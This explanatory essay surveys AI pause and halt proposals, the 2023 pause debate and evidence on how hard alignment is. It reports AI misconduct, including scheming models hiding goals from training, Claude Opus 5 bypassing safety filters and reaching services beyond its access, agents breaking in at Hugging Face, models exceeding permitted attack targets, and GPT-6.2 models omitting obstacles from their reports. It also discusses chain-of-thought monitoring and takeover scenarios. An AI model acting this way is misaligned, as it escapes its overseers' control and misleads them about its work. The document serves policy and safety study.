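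Plan A does include measures to slow this research. The transparency supplement says the United States and China would directly limit how fast companies improve their algorithms. It also argues that publication weakens the incentive to look for better ones. For example, a company today might try to get ahead by developing AI systems that reason in a form people cannot read. Under Plan A, its competitors would immediately share the advantage, and the company would lose a useful way of monitoring its models. The commenter was not persuaded, because researchers have often given away important discoveries without needing to profit from them. Google's researchers, for example, published the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

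Openness also helps secret projects. The supplement very roughly estimates that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to these projects under Plan A, compared with 14% if researchers had to stay inside sealed data centres. It accepts the leaks because it treats poor regulation as a bigger worry than secret projects. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* adds that banned techniques do not disappear, so a company or country that broke the agreement could start using them all at once and quickly get far ahead.

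Secrecy has a similar problem. Another commenter pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew about a very efficient algorithm, each could use it without the other finding out. The first commenter agreed that this would still be very bad, but defended secrecy mainly as a way to gain time. One of the plan's authors was open to restricting what researchers may share if there were enough political will, but worried that this would worsen public debate about AI risks.

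This argument stemmed from a disagreement about alignment. The first commenter put the chance of extinction or permanent loss of control at 98% if the major companies kept advancing in anything like the way they do now. Someone who believes that would see very little good in watching the companies closely while they continue. The plan's author replied that Plan S, the group's name for a complete stop, was a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A".

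## The case for a halt with no end date

Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can make superintelligence safe merely by developing it more slowly and carefully, because the necessary knowledge doesn't exist yet. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", everyone will die. This claim is limited to today's methods and understanding, so it leaves open that people could one day build a superintelligence safely. In the book's online *Resources for Chapter 13*, they call for a global ban on advanced AI development "for a long period of time", and accept that this period will be finite.

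### How training could produce the wrong goals

The argument starts with how developers make AI. Training adjusts billions or trillions of numbers inside a model until its outputs score well. No programmer specifies the model's goals, and nobody can yet read the numbers well enough to tell what it will pursue in a new situation. Models with very different goals can earn the same score. For example, a model that aims to help its users and one that aims for high ratings will behave alike until the second has a better way to get high ratings than helping.

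Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who left descendants, but humans ended up wanting things like sweet food rather than wanting descendants above all else. Eating sweet food helped their ancestors survive and have children, but when people became clever enough, they invented sweeteners with no calories. An AI trained to be helpful might similarly end up wanting things that happened to go along with helpfulness during training.

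The next step is that such an AI would probably be deadly if it were powerful enough. Most goals don't require humans to be alive, and almost any large goal is easier to reach with more energy and materials, and with nobody able to switch the AI off. Researchers at MIRI describe two ways this could lead to extinction. The AI might kill people on purpose to stop them from building a competitor, or it might kill them as a side effect of what it does with the planet.

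One objection is that developers, unlike evolution, can study a model, notice that it has learned the wrong thing, and train it again. Another is that an AI might be good enough even if it cares about people imperfectly. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that retraining solves the problem, because it can teach a model to pass its developers' tests without changing its goals.

### Only one try

Engineers usually make machines safe by learning from failures. When a plane crashes, investigators find the cause and the next planes are safer. Yudkowsky and Soares think this method stops working once an AI is able to take over. They argue that tests on weaker systems may not show how an AI will behave once it could defeat humanity, and that if the first AI with that ability has the wrong goals, no one will survive to fix the next one. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers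 can test on the ground but can't repair in space.

Someone who expects AI to improve gradually can reply that the first AI able to take over will be only a little more capable than the one before it, so lessons from earlier failures, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, should still apply. Yudkowsky and Soares think a small gain in capability can still change an AI's behaviour a lot if it gives the AI its first realistic chance of taking over.

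If they are right, a pause of fixed length may only postpone the disaster. To use invented numbers, if the missing science will take 20 years, a company that pauses for two years will resume 18 years too early. It may also have many more chips than when it stopped.

But this conclusion depends on being confident that the science will take longer than the pause. MIRI's researchers accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, and object only that it might not be enough. Suppose there is a 30% chance that five years would be enough. A five-year pause would then be well worth having, but there would still be a 70% chance that development would restart with alignment unsolved.

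### The Off Switch and the Halt

MIRI's technical governance team works on how governments could stop AI development. Its May 2025 paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), proposes doing this in two stages. Governments would first build an *Off Switch*, the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development whenever they chose. They would later use it to begin a *Halt*, a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI until researchers have "justified confidence" that work can resume without catastrophic risk. Barnett and Scher think this might take decades.

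The Off Switch resembles the brakes Carlsmith wants to build, and people who think alignment is easy can support it too. Barnett and Scher expect governments to need the Halt as well as the Off Switch, but one drawback they list is that the Halt is "not a complete strategy". It gives researchers time but includes no plan for using it.

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would eventually include as many countries as possible. They estimate that the United States would gain only about six months by stopping alone, and that the United States and China would gain perhaps a couple of years if only those two stopped.

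The treaty limits training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, measured in FLOP:

| Activity | Would the treaty allow it? |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP | No |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Yes, with approval, monitoring and approved methods |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | Yes, without approval |
| Using existing AI models | Yes |
| Keeping the equivalent of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in one place (about $500,000 worth in 2025) | Only in a monitored facility |
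| Research towards more capable general AI, or research that would make the treaty harder to verify | No |
| Building AI for specific uses, such as self-driving cars | Yes |

These limits are strict. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times the maximum to train its R1 model, and OpenAI about five times for gpt-oss-120B, a model anyone can download. People could keep using both models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

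Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they consider it unavoidable here. Better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given level of capability by about two-thirds each year. If this continued, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take only 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. Governments could ignore this problem during a pause of a few months, but not during a halt that might last decades. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research. Governments could check on these people through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

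Advocates of a halt with no end date also want to stop AI development now rather than when it nears human level, because nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous system. Once such a system exists, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones. Greenblatt and Larsen would accept that danger to get more useful safety research before a pause.

The treaty would have major drawbacks. People would miss out on benefits from better AI, the United States would give up its lead, and governments would gain powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues think superintelligence would concentrate power far more than the treaty would, perhaps in one to ten people.

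Their case for the treaty doesn't depend on extinction being nearly certain, as the book claims. They argue that even a 10% chance would be unacceptable. But they report that Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10–25%, and he opposes a halt. He thinks careful development can make the risk very small, and they don't. So the two sides disagree less about how large the risk is now than about whether anyone can reduce it while still building more capable AI.

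### Plan S

The AI Futures Project says people should prefer Plan S, the complete stop, to its own Plan A to the extent that they believe two things:

1. The international agreement would be stable.
2. Building more capable AI early in the agreement would not help much with safety, or would add more risk than the help is worth.

The group leans toward the opposite view on both. Lifland estimates a roughly 35–40% chance that an international agreement dissolves or is badly weakened within five years. If Plan A collapsed after three years, researchers would at least have had three years of help from better AI, whereas under Plan S they would have had the same amount of time but much less useful work from AI.

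Lifland thinks the two plans would be close, and Plan S might be better, if the agreement were very unlikely to fail. Even then, he would want people to build superintelligence within about 30 to 100 years, because of other dangers such as pandemics, nuclear war and secret AI projects.

Under his favoured version of Plan S, companies would stop improving AI for at least three to five years and then move towards superintelligence much more slowly than in Plan A, so the halt isn't really indefinite. The project also says that the best versions recognise from the start that the agreement will end, and use the first few years to plan what comes next. Someone could support this version without accepting Yudkowsky and Soares's argument.

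*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of AI 2040's authors, gives a reason to doubt that an early halt would teach researchers much. If people had stopped AI development to study safety before the transformer was invented, they would have had to discard most of what they learned. It adds that even if nobody can ever make superintelligence safe, studying more capable AI might provide better evidence of misalignment, and so help governments agree on a more stable halt.

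Soares has a similar hope for Plan A, which he calls the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen in a reply included in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. He doubts it would work as written, but thinks it might convince world leaders to switch to Plan S. He expects people who use AI systems to work on alignment to converge on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer is probably that they should back off from superintelligence, and he doubts they would listen. More help from AI could then make things worse by giving people confidence in a solution that doesn't work.

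Lifland grants that the first phase of Plan S would be harder to get wrong than Plan A because it is simpler. But officials would have to judge which systems are safe as soon as anyone wanted to restart AI development.

### What would end the halt

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions, while leaving the details open:

- Alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in their field.
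- Experts agree that the methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Governments can prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous AI.
- A single AI project, which the whole world can monitor, is ready to proceed with caution.

World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

The first condition is hard to reconcile with the argument for the halt. Under the treaty, researchers could build their track record only on existing models and small new ones. But Yudkowsky and Soares say that success with weak systems doesn't show that a method will work on a superintelligence. If so, even a perfect record wouldn't show that it was safe to restart. More capable models could provide more relevant evidence, but building them would require lifting the halt.

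A deeper theory might solve this problem. Engineers can calculate how much weight a bridge will hold before anyone drives across it. If researchers understood AI equally well, they could predict a model's goals from how its developers trained it. Checking those predictions on small models would then give them a reason to trust the theory's predictions about larger models that nobody has tested.

Nobody knows how to get this understanding. A proof would require a precise definition of what it means for an AI to leave people in control, and its assumptions would have to hold in the real world. MIRI, founded in 2000, began with technical research on alignment but has shifted its focus towards policy and communication since 2023. That shift gives little reason to expect a theory soon, though it doesn't show that one is impossible.

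An expert consensus might be easier to recognise, but governments would have to decide whose opinion counts. If they required nearly everyone to agree, a few holdouts could prolong the halt forever. If they asked only the people who wanted to build superintelligence, they might get a consensus too early. Soares's worry about people converging on wrong answers also applies to experts.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest making people smarter so that they could help solve alignment. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that monitoring can't last forever and that "some other off-ramp will be needed". One attraction is that enhanced researchers would still be human, so nobody would have to trust the work to an AI whose goals they can't check.

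But this could take a very long time. A commenter on Plan A who is starting an organisation to study cognitive enhancement thinks that improving adults' intelligence is much harder than changing the genes people are born with, and that the genetic approach is quite likely to work within a couple of decades. The children would then need another 20 or 25 years to become researchers, so they might not start work on alignment until about 2070. In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, one of Lifland's co-authors reports his estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or significantly weakening within a decade. If the risk stayed the same in every later decade, the slowdown would have about a one in 16 chance of lasting 40 years without either happening.

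A halt could also end with alignment unsolved. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might come to believe a secret project was close to superintelligence. They would then have to either let the project continue or abandon the agreement and build their own.

### What supporters believe, and where they differ

Supporters of a halt are most pessimistic about the first two of the three estimates. They think alignment requires knowledge that nobody has, or at least that nobody can rule this out. They also expect little reliable help from AI. Scher and colleagues argue that early human-level systems may be unable to solve the problem quickly, and that more capable ones might solve it but would be more dangerous to build. Either kind might also be misaligned, and people would still have to get useful work out of it.

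Supporters of a halt with no end date need to be more optimistic that it can last, since a global ban might have to hold for decades. But they don't need to think this is likely. Someone who thinks continuing has a 95% chance of killing everyone might still prefer a halt with only a one-in-four chance of lasting long enough. Someone who puts the danger at 20% might reasonably reject the same halt, especially if its failure would lead to a faster race.

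Supporters can want the same halt for different reasons. Some expect alignment to take decades. Others think researchers might solve it much sooner, but doubt that anyone could tell a real solution from one that only looked right. Scher and colleagues think that alignment is probably difficult and that it is hard to be confident in any solution, so they want an agreement that can last a long time, even if leaders later decide to end it early.

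These reasons would lead to different decisions if someone invented a reliable test of an AI's goals. People who mainly doubted that they could recognise a solution might be willing to restart development within a few years, once a system passed. People who expect alignment to take decades would also welcome the test, but they would expect every system to fail it for a long time.

Other people who want to limit AI see less need for a way to end a halt. They think humanity could get nearly all the benefits it really wants from AI not much more capable than today's, so it would give up relatively little in a long halt.

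## How the 2023 AI pause debate divided

If beliefs about alignment difficulty determine how long a delay people want, optimists and pessimists about alignment should disagree about the same proposal. In September 2023, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on whether to push for a pause in AI development. It took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Scott Alexander, who summarised the debate in *Pause For Thought* (2023), writes that everyone involved thought AI was dangerous and might even destroy the world, but they couldn't agree on what a pause meant, whether one was possible or whether it would help.

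### A letter nobody would defend

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. According to the wiki page *Pause Advocacy*, more than 30,000 people signed the letter and the companies ignored the request. The debate's organisers found no one to argue for the letter's proposal, although many of the contributors had signed it.

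Alexander thinks the letter was a compromise that people signed to show support for various other plans. Most people expected companies to need more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway. A pause might also create an overhang, and companies that ignored the pause would gain on those that obeyed it. You therefore can't tell from a signature how fast the signer wanted AI to advance. The same is true of the letter that company employees signed in 2026.

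The EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* dates the debate's main essays between 16 and 25 September. The essays are more useful because most contributors defended a particular view, but they chose their own subjects and seldom responded to each other. Most of the back-and-forth took place in the 167 comments under an essay by the AI researcher Nora Belrose.

### What six contributors believed

The table gives the views of six contributors whose conclusions differed widely. "Not stated" means the essay takes no position. Matthew Barnett is not the Barnett who co-wrote MIRI's 2025 paper on the Off Switch.

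| Contributor | How hard alignment is | Learning from stronger models | Enforcement | Preferred pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Manheim | Set aside as a separate question | Not stated | No one could enforce an immediate pause; wants an international regulator | No pause yet; then open-ended limits on dangerous models, which experts could relax |
| Nora Belrose | Going well; AI is easier to shape than a person | Essential | Some countries would stay out, and a global pause would risk tyranny | No pause |
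| Matthew Barnett | A good outcome is plausible by default | Not stated | A long pause would probably need a global police state | No long pause; undecided about a brief one |
| Quintin Pope | AI is much easier to control than people | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated; judges rules by whether they concentrate power |
| Rob Bensinger | So hard that survival requires far more time | Wants less opaque kinds of AI | Points to Yudkowsky's policy proposals | A full stop |
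| Holly Elmore | Not stated; allows that no one may ever solve it | Rejects waiting for them | Feasible, because few companies can make the chips or train the models | A global halt until it is safe to proceed |

Barnett was optimistic partly because GPT-4 seemed to understand most of the nuances of human morality and act on them, whereas earlier writers had expected it to be very hard to specify human values to a machine. He accepted that an AI could hide its intentions, but saw no strong reason to expect it to. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he also argues that judging an action is usually easier than coming up with it, so people should be able to spot bad behaviour in an AI slightly smarter than they are. Once they have aligned that AI, it can help them align a smarter one, and so on.

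Two contributors deliberately avoided the question of how hard alignment is. In *What's in a Pause?*, Manheim (2023) asked everyone to take the uncertainty about the risks as given and discuss what a pause would involve. Elmore wanted companies to have to prove that their AI was safe, so she didn't need to prove that it was dangerous.

She also opposed waiting to pause until just before AI becomes dangerous, as supporters of a brief buffer suggest. She doubted that anyone knew where that point was, and she thought a pause so close to superintelligence would be precarious because a single violation might be enough to reach it. Trying to time a pause exactly was also risky, because no one could say how long it would take to win support for one.

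The contributors disagreed about enforcement as sharply as they did about the difficulty of alignment. Manheim wanted every country to immediately pass a law, effective in 2025, banning companies from training or deploying models larger than GPT-4 unless an international regulator had reviewed them. The limits would have no end date, but experts could relax them for types of AI they came to consider safe.

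Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, thought a global agreement to pause AI was very unlikely. She expected some governments to refuse and to invest more in AI while the others paused. She also thought a pause was likely to create an overhang, where chips keep improving and AI capability jumps once the pause ends. If chips' performance for a given price doubled every two and a half years, it would be 16 times as high after a ten-year pause. She thought almost all the risk from misaligned AI came from sudden jumps in capability, because people would have too little time to notice a problem and correct it. If governments did enforce a global pause, she put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30–40%.

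Barnett also worried about tyranny. He thought training a human-level AI might eventually take only about 10^24 FLOP, the level above which MIRI's later draft treaty would ban training. That much computing cost around $1 million in 2023 and was getting cheaper, so a lasting ban would have to reach far beyond a few large companies. He also cited past moratoria on other technologies to warn that a temporary pause might become permanent. He gave a 10–50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years.

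Pope agreed that AI might concentrate power, but he thought a pause could either reduce or worsen that risk. A pause at all the leading companies could let others catch up, which would spread power out, while a pause at only half of them would put the rest further ahead.

### The white-box argument

Belrose gave a reason for optimism that she believed no one had yet published, which she called the white-box argument. She compared developing AI to raising children. Parents can't see or edit the connections in a child's brain, so they rely on crude tools such as praise, punishment and setting an example. These work surprisingly well, and most people turn out reasonably kind. AI developers have far better tools, because they can read and change every number in a model.

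They use this access in training. A method called backpropagation calculates how to adjust each of the model's numbers to improve its score fastest. The training program makes a small adjustment to all of them in that direction and repeats the process many times. This is called gradient descent.

Belrose thinks it would be almost impossible for a model to trick this process. If a model gives helpful answers while secretly planning to kill its users, the plan is part of what the model computes, so the calculation covers it too. Training tends to favour the simplest way to score well, and the plan doesn't improve the answers, so Belrose expects training to make such a plan less likely.

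She sees support for this in biology. The brain's reward system also changes neural connections directly, and its design is simple enough to fit in our genes. Yet it reliably gives people empathy for their friends and a desire to care for their children. If such a simple system can do that, she argues, similarly simple methods should be able to align at least human-level AI.

The main reply is that a deceptive model could score as well as an honest one. Alexander reports that Rafael Harth, Steven Byrnes and others raised this objection when Belrose took the good behaviour of current models as a sign that alignment was going well. A scheming model might give good answers so that its developers won't retrain it. Its hidden goal would then be the reason it scores well, so removing the goal wouldn't raise its score, and gradient descent might leave it in place. Developers could look at every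 number in the model without noticing the goal, because they don't know what most of the numbers mean.

The argument depends on whether training is more likely to produce a model that wants to help or one that has some other goal and pretends to want to help. Some researchers expect the model to pretend, because a huge number of goals would give it a reason to behave well in training. Pope disagreed because he thought training favours short chains of computation, which can fit into a model in more ways than long ones. A model that has to work out how to fake good behaviour needs a longer chain than one that just behaves well.

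The behaviour of 2023 models couldn't settle this disagreement. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had openly threatened a user, which Pope took as evidence that models at GPT-4's level don't hide their bad behaviour. A commenter replied that GPT-4 was too weak to hold back bad behaviour until a better opportunity, even if its goals favoured waiting.

### Alexander's five categories

Alexander sorted the proposals in the debate into five groups:

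- **Simple pause:** companies stop for six months, or some other fixed period. No one argued for this.
- **Surgical pause:** developers stop just before AI becomes dangerous, for as long as their lead allows. An anonymous researcher at a major AI company discussed this approach.
- **Regulatory pause:** development waits until governments have set up an agency that can test new models and reject dangerous ones. Manheim and Thomas Larsen each proposed a version.
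- **Total stop:** nobody builds more advanced AI, perhaps for decades. Bensinger defended this, and Elmore's essay took it as its starting point.
- **No pause:** development continues at its present rate. This was Belrose's position.

He noted that Barnett opposed most kinds of pause but would consider licensing, and that Pope's concerns differed from those of most other contributors.

The surgical pause is essentially the brief buffer. In Alexander's example, if the West is about to build dangerous AI and China is two years behind, the West should pause for just under two years. The regulatory pause resembles an adaptive slowdown because progress can resume whenever the regulator approves it. The total stop is close to an indefinite halt, but Alexander doubted it could last beyond a few decades.

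Alexander thought the choice between a regulator and a total stop depended largely on beliefs about alignment. If an AI could convince a regulator that it was safe when it wasn't, or do serious harm during testing, regulation would fail and only a total stop would help. People who expect tests to work could prefer a regulator because they think regulation would last longer than a stop. He pointed out that many industries stay heavily regulated for decades with few complaints.

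### Karnofsky's conditional commitments

In October 2023, a month after the debate, Holden Karnofsky of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy published *We're Not Ready*, explaining why he wasn't campaigning for the pause he wanted. He thought that if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon, using much the same approach as they were then, there was a 10–90% chance that misaligned AI would end up running the world. If everyone had shared his views, he would have wanted an immediate global pause, covering better chips and algorithms as well as larger models. The pause would end once people could go a little further with negligible risk, and another might start soon afterwards. He thought this process of pausing and advancing might take decades.

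But Karnofsky worried that campaigning for this would produce only a partial pause. Governments might, for example, ban large training runs but allow work on chips and algorithms, and AI could then advance extremely fast once the ban ended. He thought a US law limiting the size of training runs would probably be good if it had broad public support, even if enforcement was weak at first and no other countries took part. He thought a poorly enforced executive order that the next president was likely to overturn would be bad, though he had little confidence in either judgement.

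Karnofsky therefore supported responsible scaling policies, under which companies would pause only if their safeguards fell behind. He thought people who disagreed about the risk could support such policies more easily than an immediate pause. He also said the policies were not enough, and that governments should eventually impose stricter rules than companies chose for themselves. In the comments, readers argued over whether Anthropic's policy at the time made clear when the company would pause. One pointed out that it didn't specify how long a pause would last or what would end it.

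He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. A commenter wondered whether this was why he favoured company policies over a pause. These ties may have influenced him, but Belrose, who was far more optimistic about alignment, also thought a partial pause could be worse than none.

### How well difficulty predicted pace

Belrose, Barnett and Bensinger all fit the hypothesis that people who think alignment is harder want a longer delay. Belrose and Barnett were optimistic and opposed a long pause, while Bensinger was very pessimistic and wanted a full stop. Barnett's reasoning shows how views on risk and views on a pause can be connected. He agreed that a global police state would be better than an AI catastrophe if the catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he didn't think the evidence for such a catastrophe was strong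 enough. A commenter told him he probably gave more weight to the drawbacks of a pause because he worried less about AI killing everyone.

Manheim probably fits too. His essay takes no position on how hard alignment is, but he wrote in the comments that a misaligned superintelligence would almost certainly destroy the world, and that no one yet knew how to prove an advanced AI safe.

It is harder to show that beliefs about difficulty caused these preferences. The optimists who opposed a long pause also thought enforcing it would be harmful, so either their optimism or that concern could explain their position. Belrose wrote that even a pause that helped alignment research would probably be bad overall because of its side effects. If she became pessimistic about alignment, she might still oppose a pause that only Western countries joined.

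People's beliefs about alignment difficulty did not always predict their positions on a pause. Pope was at least as optimistic as Belrose, but he neither supported nor opposed pauses in general. Elmore wanted one of the longest delays without claiming that alignment was hard, partly because she also hoped a pause would protect jobs and limit misinformation. Karnofsky wanted a pause of perhaps decades, as his view of the risk would suggest, but he supported a much weaker policy because of his doubts about politics.

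Some of the disagreement was about what "pause" meant. Manheim complained that Belrose was attacking a temporary pause by a few countries, whereas he wanted lasting international regulation. She replied that his plan would probably lead to a pause by too few countries. Alexander makes fun of a similar misunderstanding in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue in which a supporter describes both China and the West slowing down, and the opponent keeps asking what happens when China doesn't.

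Manheim came to largely agree with the hypothesis. In a second essay, published during the debate, he wrote that Belrose had convinced him that most of the disagreement was about predictions rather than values. He said that optimists about alignment opposed pausing, while most pessimists were open to evidence that particular systems were safe. He expected people's views to converge as the evidence came in. But six essays by people who chose to take part can't show how common this pattern is.

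### Who has changed their mind

Manheim also revised some of his views in his second essay, on 22 September 2023. The commenter Gerald Monroe had persuaded him that a full moratorium would be harder to achieve than he had claimed, though not that it was practically impossible. Barnett had mostly persuaded him that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. These changes were about enforcement and durability, and he reported no change in his view of alignment.

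Barnett and Elmore restated their positions in emails that Alexander published in October 2023. Barnett argued that a ban on AI can't allow exceptions, because banning it in the United States isn't enough if someone can train it in Switzerland. Elmore said that most people campaigning for a pause, including her, wanted a long one, to give alignment research or regulation time to succeed and to keep people alive if alignment turned out to be impossible. She founded the US branch of the campaign group PauseAI and, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, spoke at a protest called Stop the AI Race. The table's entries for Belrose, Pope and Bensinger date from 2023 and may not match their current views.

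Two other contributors later helped write the plans for a slowdown and a halt. Larsen, whose 2023 proposal Alexander counted as a regulatory pause, co-wrote *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. Aaron Scher contributed the essay *It's not obvious that getting dangerous AI later is better* to the debate on 23 September 2023. By May 2025 he had co-written MIRI's proposal for a halt that might last decades.

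Alexander has also come to favour a longer pause. In 2023 he put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but thought that without AI, civilisation had a more than 50% chance of collapsing or badly declining within a century. He therefore preferred short, carefully designed pauses, and would consider a stronger one if enough countries cooperated. In *Against SURA* (2026), he said he would prefer a global pause lasting decades.

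## What is known about how hard alignment is

In 2023 Manheim expected optimists and pessimists about alignment to converge as the evidence came in. There is far more evidence now, but they still disagree, partly because "alignment is hard" can mean three different things:

- **Chance of failure:** how likely people are to lose control of AI if development continues at full speed.
- **Amount of work:** how much research and engineering, and of what kind, it would take to make that risk low.
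- **Noticing in time:** whether developers would find out that their methods had failed while they could still do something about it.

Suppose Ana and Ben both think there is a 40% chance that people lose control of AI if it advances at full speed. Ana thinks two years of careful engineering would cut this to 5%, and that tests would show if it hadn't. Ben thinks the work requires a new science that might take 20 years, and that a failed attempt would look just like a successful one until it was too late. Ana therefore wants a two-year delay and Ben wants a halt, but both would answer 40% in a survey that covered only the chance of losing control.

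If Ben came to believe that tests would reveal failures, he could accept slow AI progress even if he still expected the work to take 20 years, because developers could stop at the first bad result. If Ana stopped believing that tests would reveal failures, she couldn't tell whether her two years had been enough.

### Two scales from 2023

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divided the possibilities into three scenarios without saying how likely each one was. The company wanted to prepare for all of them and hoped that later evidence would show which was true. Each scenario suggests a different pace:

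| Scenario | How hard alignment is | Pace it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Methods that existed in 2023, such as training on people's ratings of a model's answers, are already largely enough | Little or no slowdown for alignment's sake |
| Intermediate | Alignment is possible but takes a lot more work | A brief buffer if the work takes months, an adaptive slowdown if it takes years or nobody knows how long |
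| Pessimistic | Nobody can align very advanced AI | A halt that never ends |

Most people in this debate hold views that fit the middle of the three scenarios. Even Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to the hard end of that scenario than to the pessimistic one, since they don't rule out a safe superintelligence one day. The three scenarios are therefore too broad to explain why one person wants a delay of one year and another wants 40.

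In a thread, Anthropic's Chris Olah described alignment difficulty as a spectrum from very easy to impossible. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023) expanded on the thread and divided the spectrum more finely. A follow-up, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, describes how the problems change along the scale. At the easy end, a model learns a slightly wrong goal. At harder levels, it hides its real goal from its developers or influences its own training to protect that goal.

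The low levels suggest at most a brief buffer, because developers can see the problem and train it away. The middle levels suggest an adaptive slowdown, because the work will take longer by an unknown amount. The high levels suggest a halt until researchers have much better methods, and the top level suggests never building such systems. According to the follow-up, alignment also gets harder to verify at higher levels. If so, evidence that would settle the question if alignment were easy might be of very little use if it is hard.

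### Anthropic's risk ratings

Anthropic regularly rates the risk that misaligned actions by its own models will contribute to a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) called this risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic still considered it very low for its Mythos Preview model, but higher than for previous models. The company made the same assessment in July in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. A system card is a report on a model's abilities and safety tests that a company publishes with the model.

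To assess Opus 5, Anthropic generated tens of thousands of test transcripts, and experts read hundreds of transcripts. The company also screened 15% of the transcripts from the model's reinforcement learning (training by reward) and monitored how the model behaved when employees used it. Opus 5 scored better overall than three other recent Claude models on an automated behavioural audit.

In fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, Opus 5 tried to get around a safety filter or network restriction, or to access a service it shouldn't have. Anthropic found that it did so to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own. At a rate of 0.01%, ten million outputs would still include 1,000 attempts. The monitoring found no malicious actions, no attempts to evade oversight and no *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly on a test). But when researchers examined the model's internal workings,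 they found cases where it was aware of being graded and didn't mention it.

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised the risk rating from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, explains that the company had become less certain after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low", although Opus 5.5 had the best scores of any model so far on the automated audit. The audit covers roughly 2,000 scenarios, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026).

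Optimists can take this as a sign that the process works, because the models kept improving and Anthropic changed its rating when it learned something new. According to *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic also extended its tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents, but the testing "still has limits".

Pessimists can reply that the incidents showed something the audit scores did not. In a review of an earlier system card, *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz argues that alignment methods are improving but capabilities are improving faster, so the risk is rising. He thinks the lack of a disaster so far is only modest evidence that the risk is low.

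A low rating also doesn't mean that alignment is easy. In its August report, Anthropic bases the rating partly on claims that the models probably aren't very good at acting covertly and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. Both claims could be true of a badly misaligned model if it were weak enough, so someone can be very worried about superintelligence and still accept the rating. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with Anthropic that its newest model, released in November, poses low risk.

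The rating also has little outside confirmation. METR (2026) spent ten business days before Opus 5.5's release testing whether the model would greatly speed up AI research, but did not assess its alignment.

### Agents that go beyond their limits

The best-known case of AI agents exceeding their limits is probably the July break-in at Hugging Face, which the models apparently carried out only to solve a test. An optimist would see an ordinary training problem, since the models had learned to put too much weight on finishing the task and too little on how they did it. A pessimist would expect misalignment to look like this at this stage, because a more capable model focused only on its task could do far more damage without any intent to harm.

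OpenAI then built a test based on the incident. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when run without the safeguards used in its public version. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, did so 0% of the time.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks based on employees' use of its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

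These results are good evidence that developers can greatly reduce a failure they know about. They suggest that at least some alignment work is engineering that companies can do within months, as Amodei believes.

These results are weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet. OpenAI designed the test after learning what had gone wrong, so a model could pass it and still exceed its limits in some new way. A score of 0% also doesn't prove that the true failure rate is zero, since a model that gets through 100 independent runs without failing could still have a rate as high as about 3%. Halving the number of serious flags is an improvement, but companies may use a better-behaved model for more work and give it more access, so the total harm could still rise.

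Progress since then has been less clear. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that its newer GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. He expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he thinks similar scores mean developers are losing ground.

### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

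Many models write out their reasoning before answering, called a *chain of thought*. Developers use other AI systems to check it for signs of misbehaviour. For example, a model that plans to fake a test result may write down the plan before carrying it out. This monitoring is one of the main ways developers might notice a failure in time.

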